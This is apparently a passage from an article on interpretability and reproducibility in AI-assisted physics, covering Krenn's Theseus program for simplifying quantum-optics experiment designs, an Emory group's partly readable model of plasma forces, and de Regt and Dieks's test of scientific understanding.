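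Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, give an example from Krenn's own work on programs that design physics experiments no human had thought of. In 2017, one of these programs found a new way to entangle photons, or link particles of light so that measurements on them are related in ways classical physics cannot explain. Researchers usually needed weeks to understand such a design. Krenn's group later built Theseus, a program that represents an experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary part. The researchers could then usually see at once why a design worked. In one case, they recognized the structure behind a solution for simple two-level quantum systems and extended it to more complex ones.

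Theseus simplifies a solution after a computer has found it to make it readable, while the Emory group made its model partly readable before training. The Emory approach requires knowing in advance which kinds of force to look for. Simplifying afterward restricts the search less, but people may still not understand the result.

David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that reproducibility matters more than interpretability. Malone points out that reproducing an AI result can require the data, the code, the model's structure and the training conditions. The Emory group published its code and trajectories, and its supplement lists the networks' layers and nonlinear functions, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Repeating the experiment requires a plasma chamber and a fast laser scanner, and neither of the two papers from early 2026 that cite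 the study reports an attempt.

Krenn and Champion discuss a practical test of understanding that the philosopher Henk de Regt developed with Dennis Dieks. By this test, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognize without an exact calculation. A system that only made correct predictions would not give them this ability.

The Emory result on wakes passes this test, because a physicist who knows about wakes can say, without calculating anything, that raising one sphere above another will weaken the push on the lower one and may turn it into a pull. Physicists have no such reasoning for the charges and cannot yet say what would happen to the exponent at 1.5 pascals.
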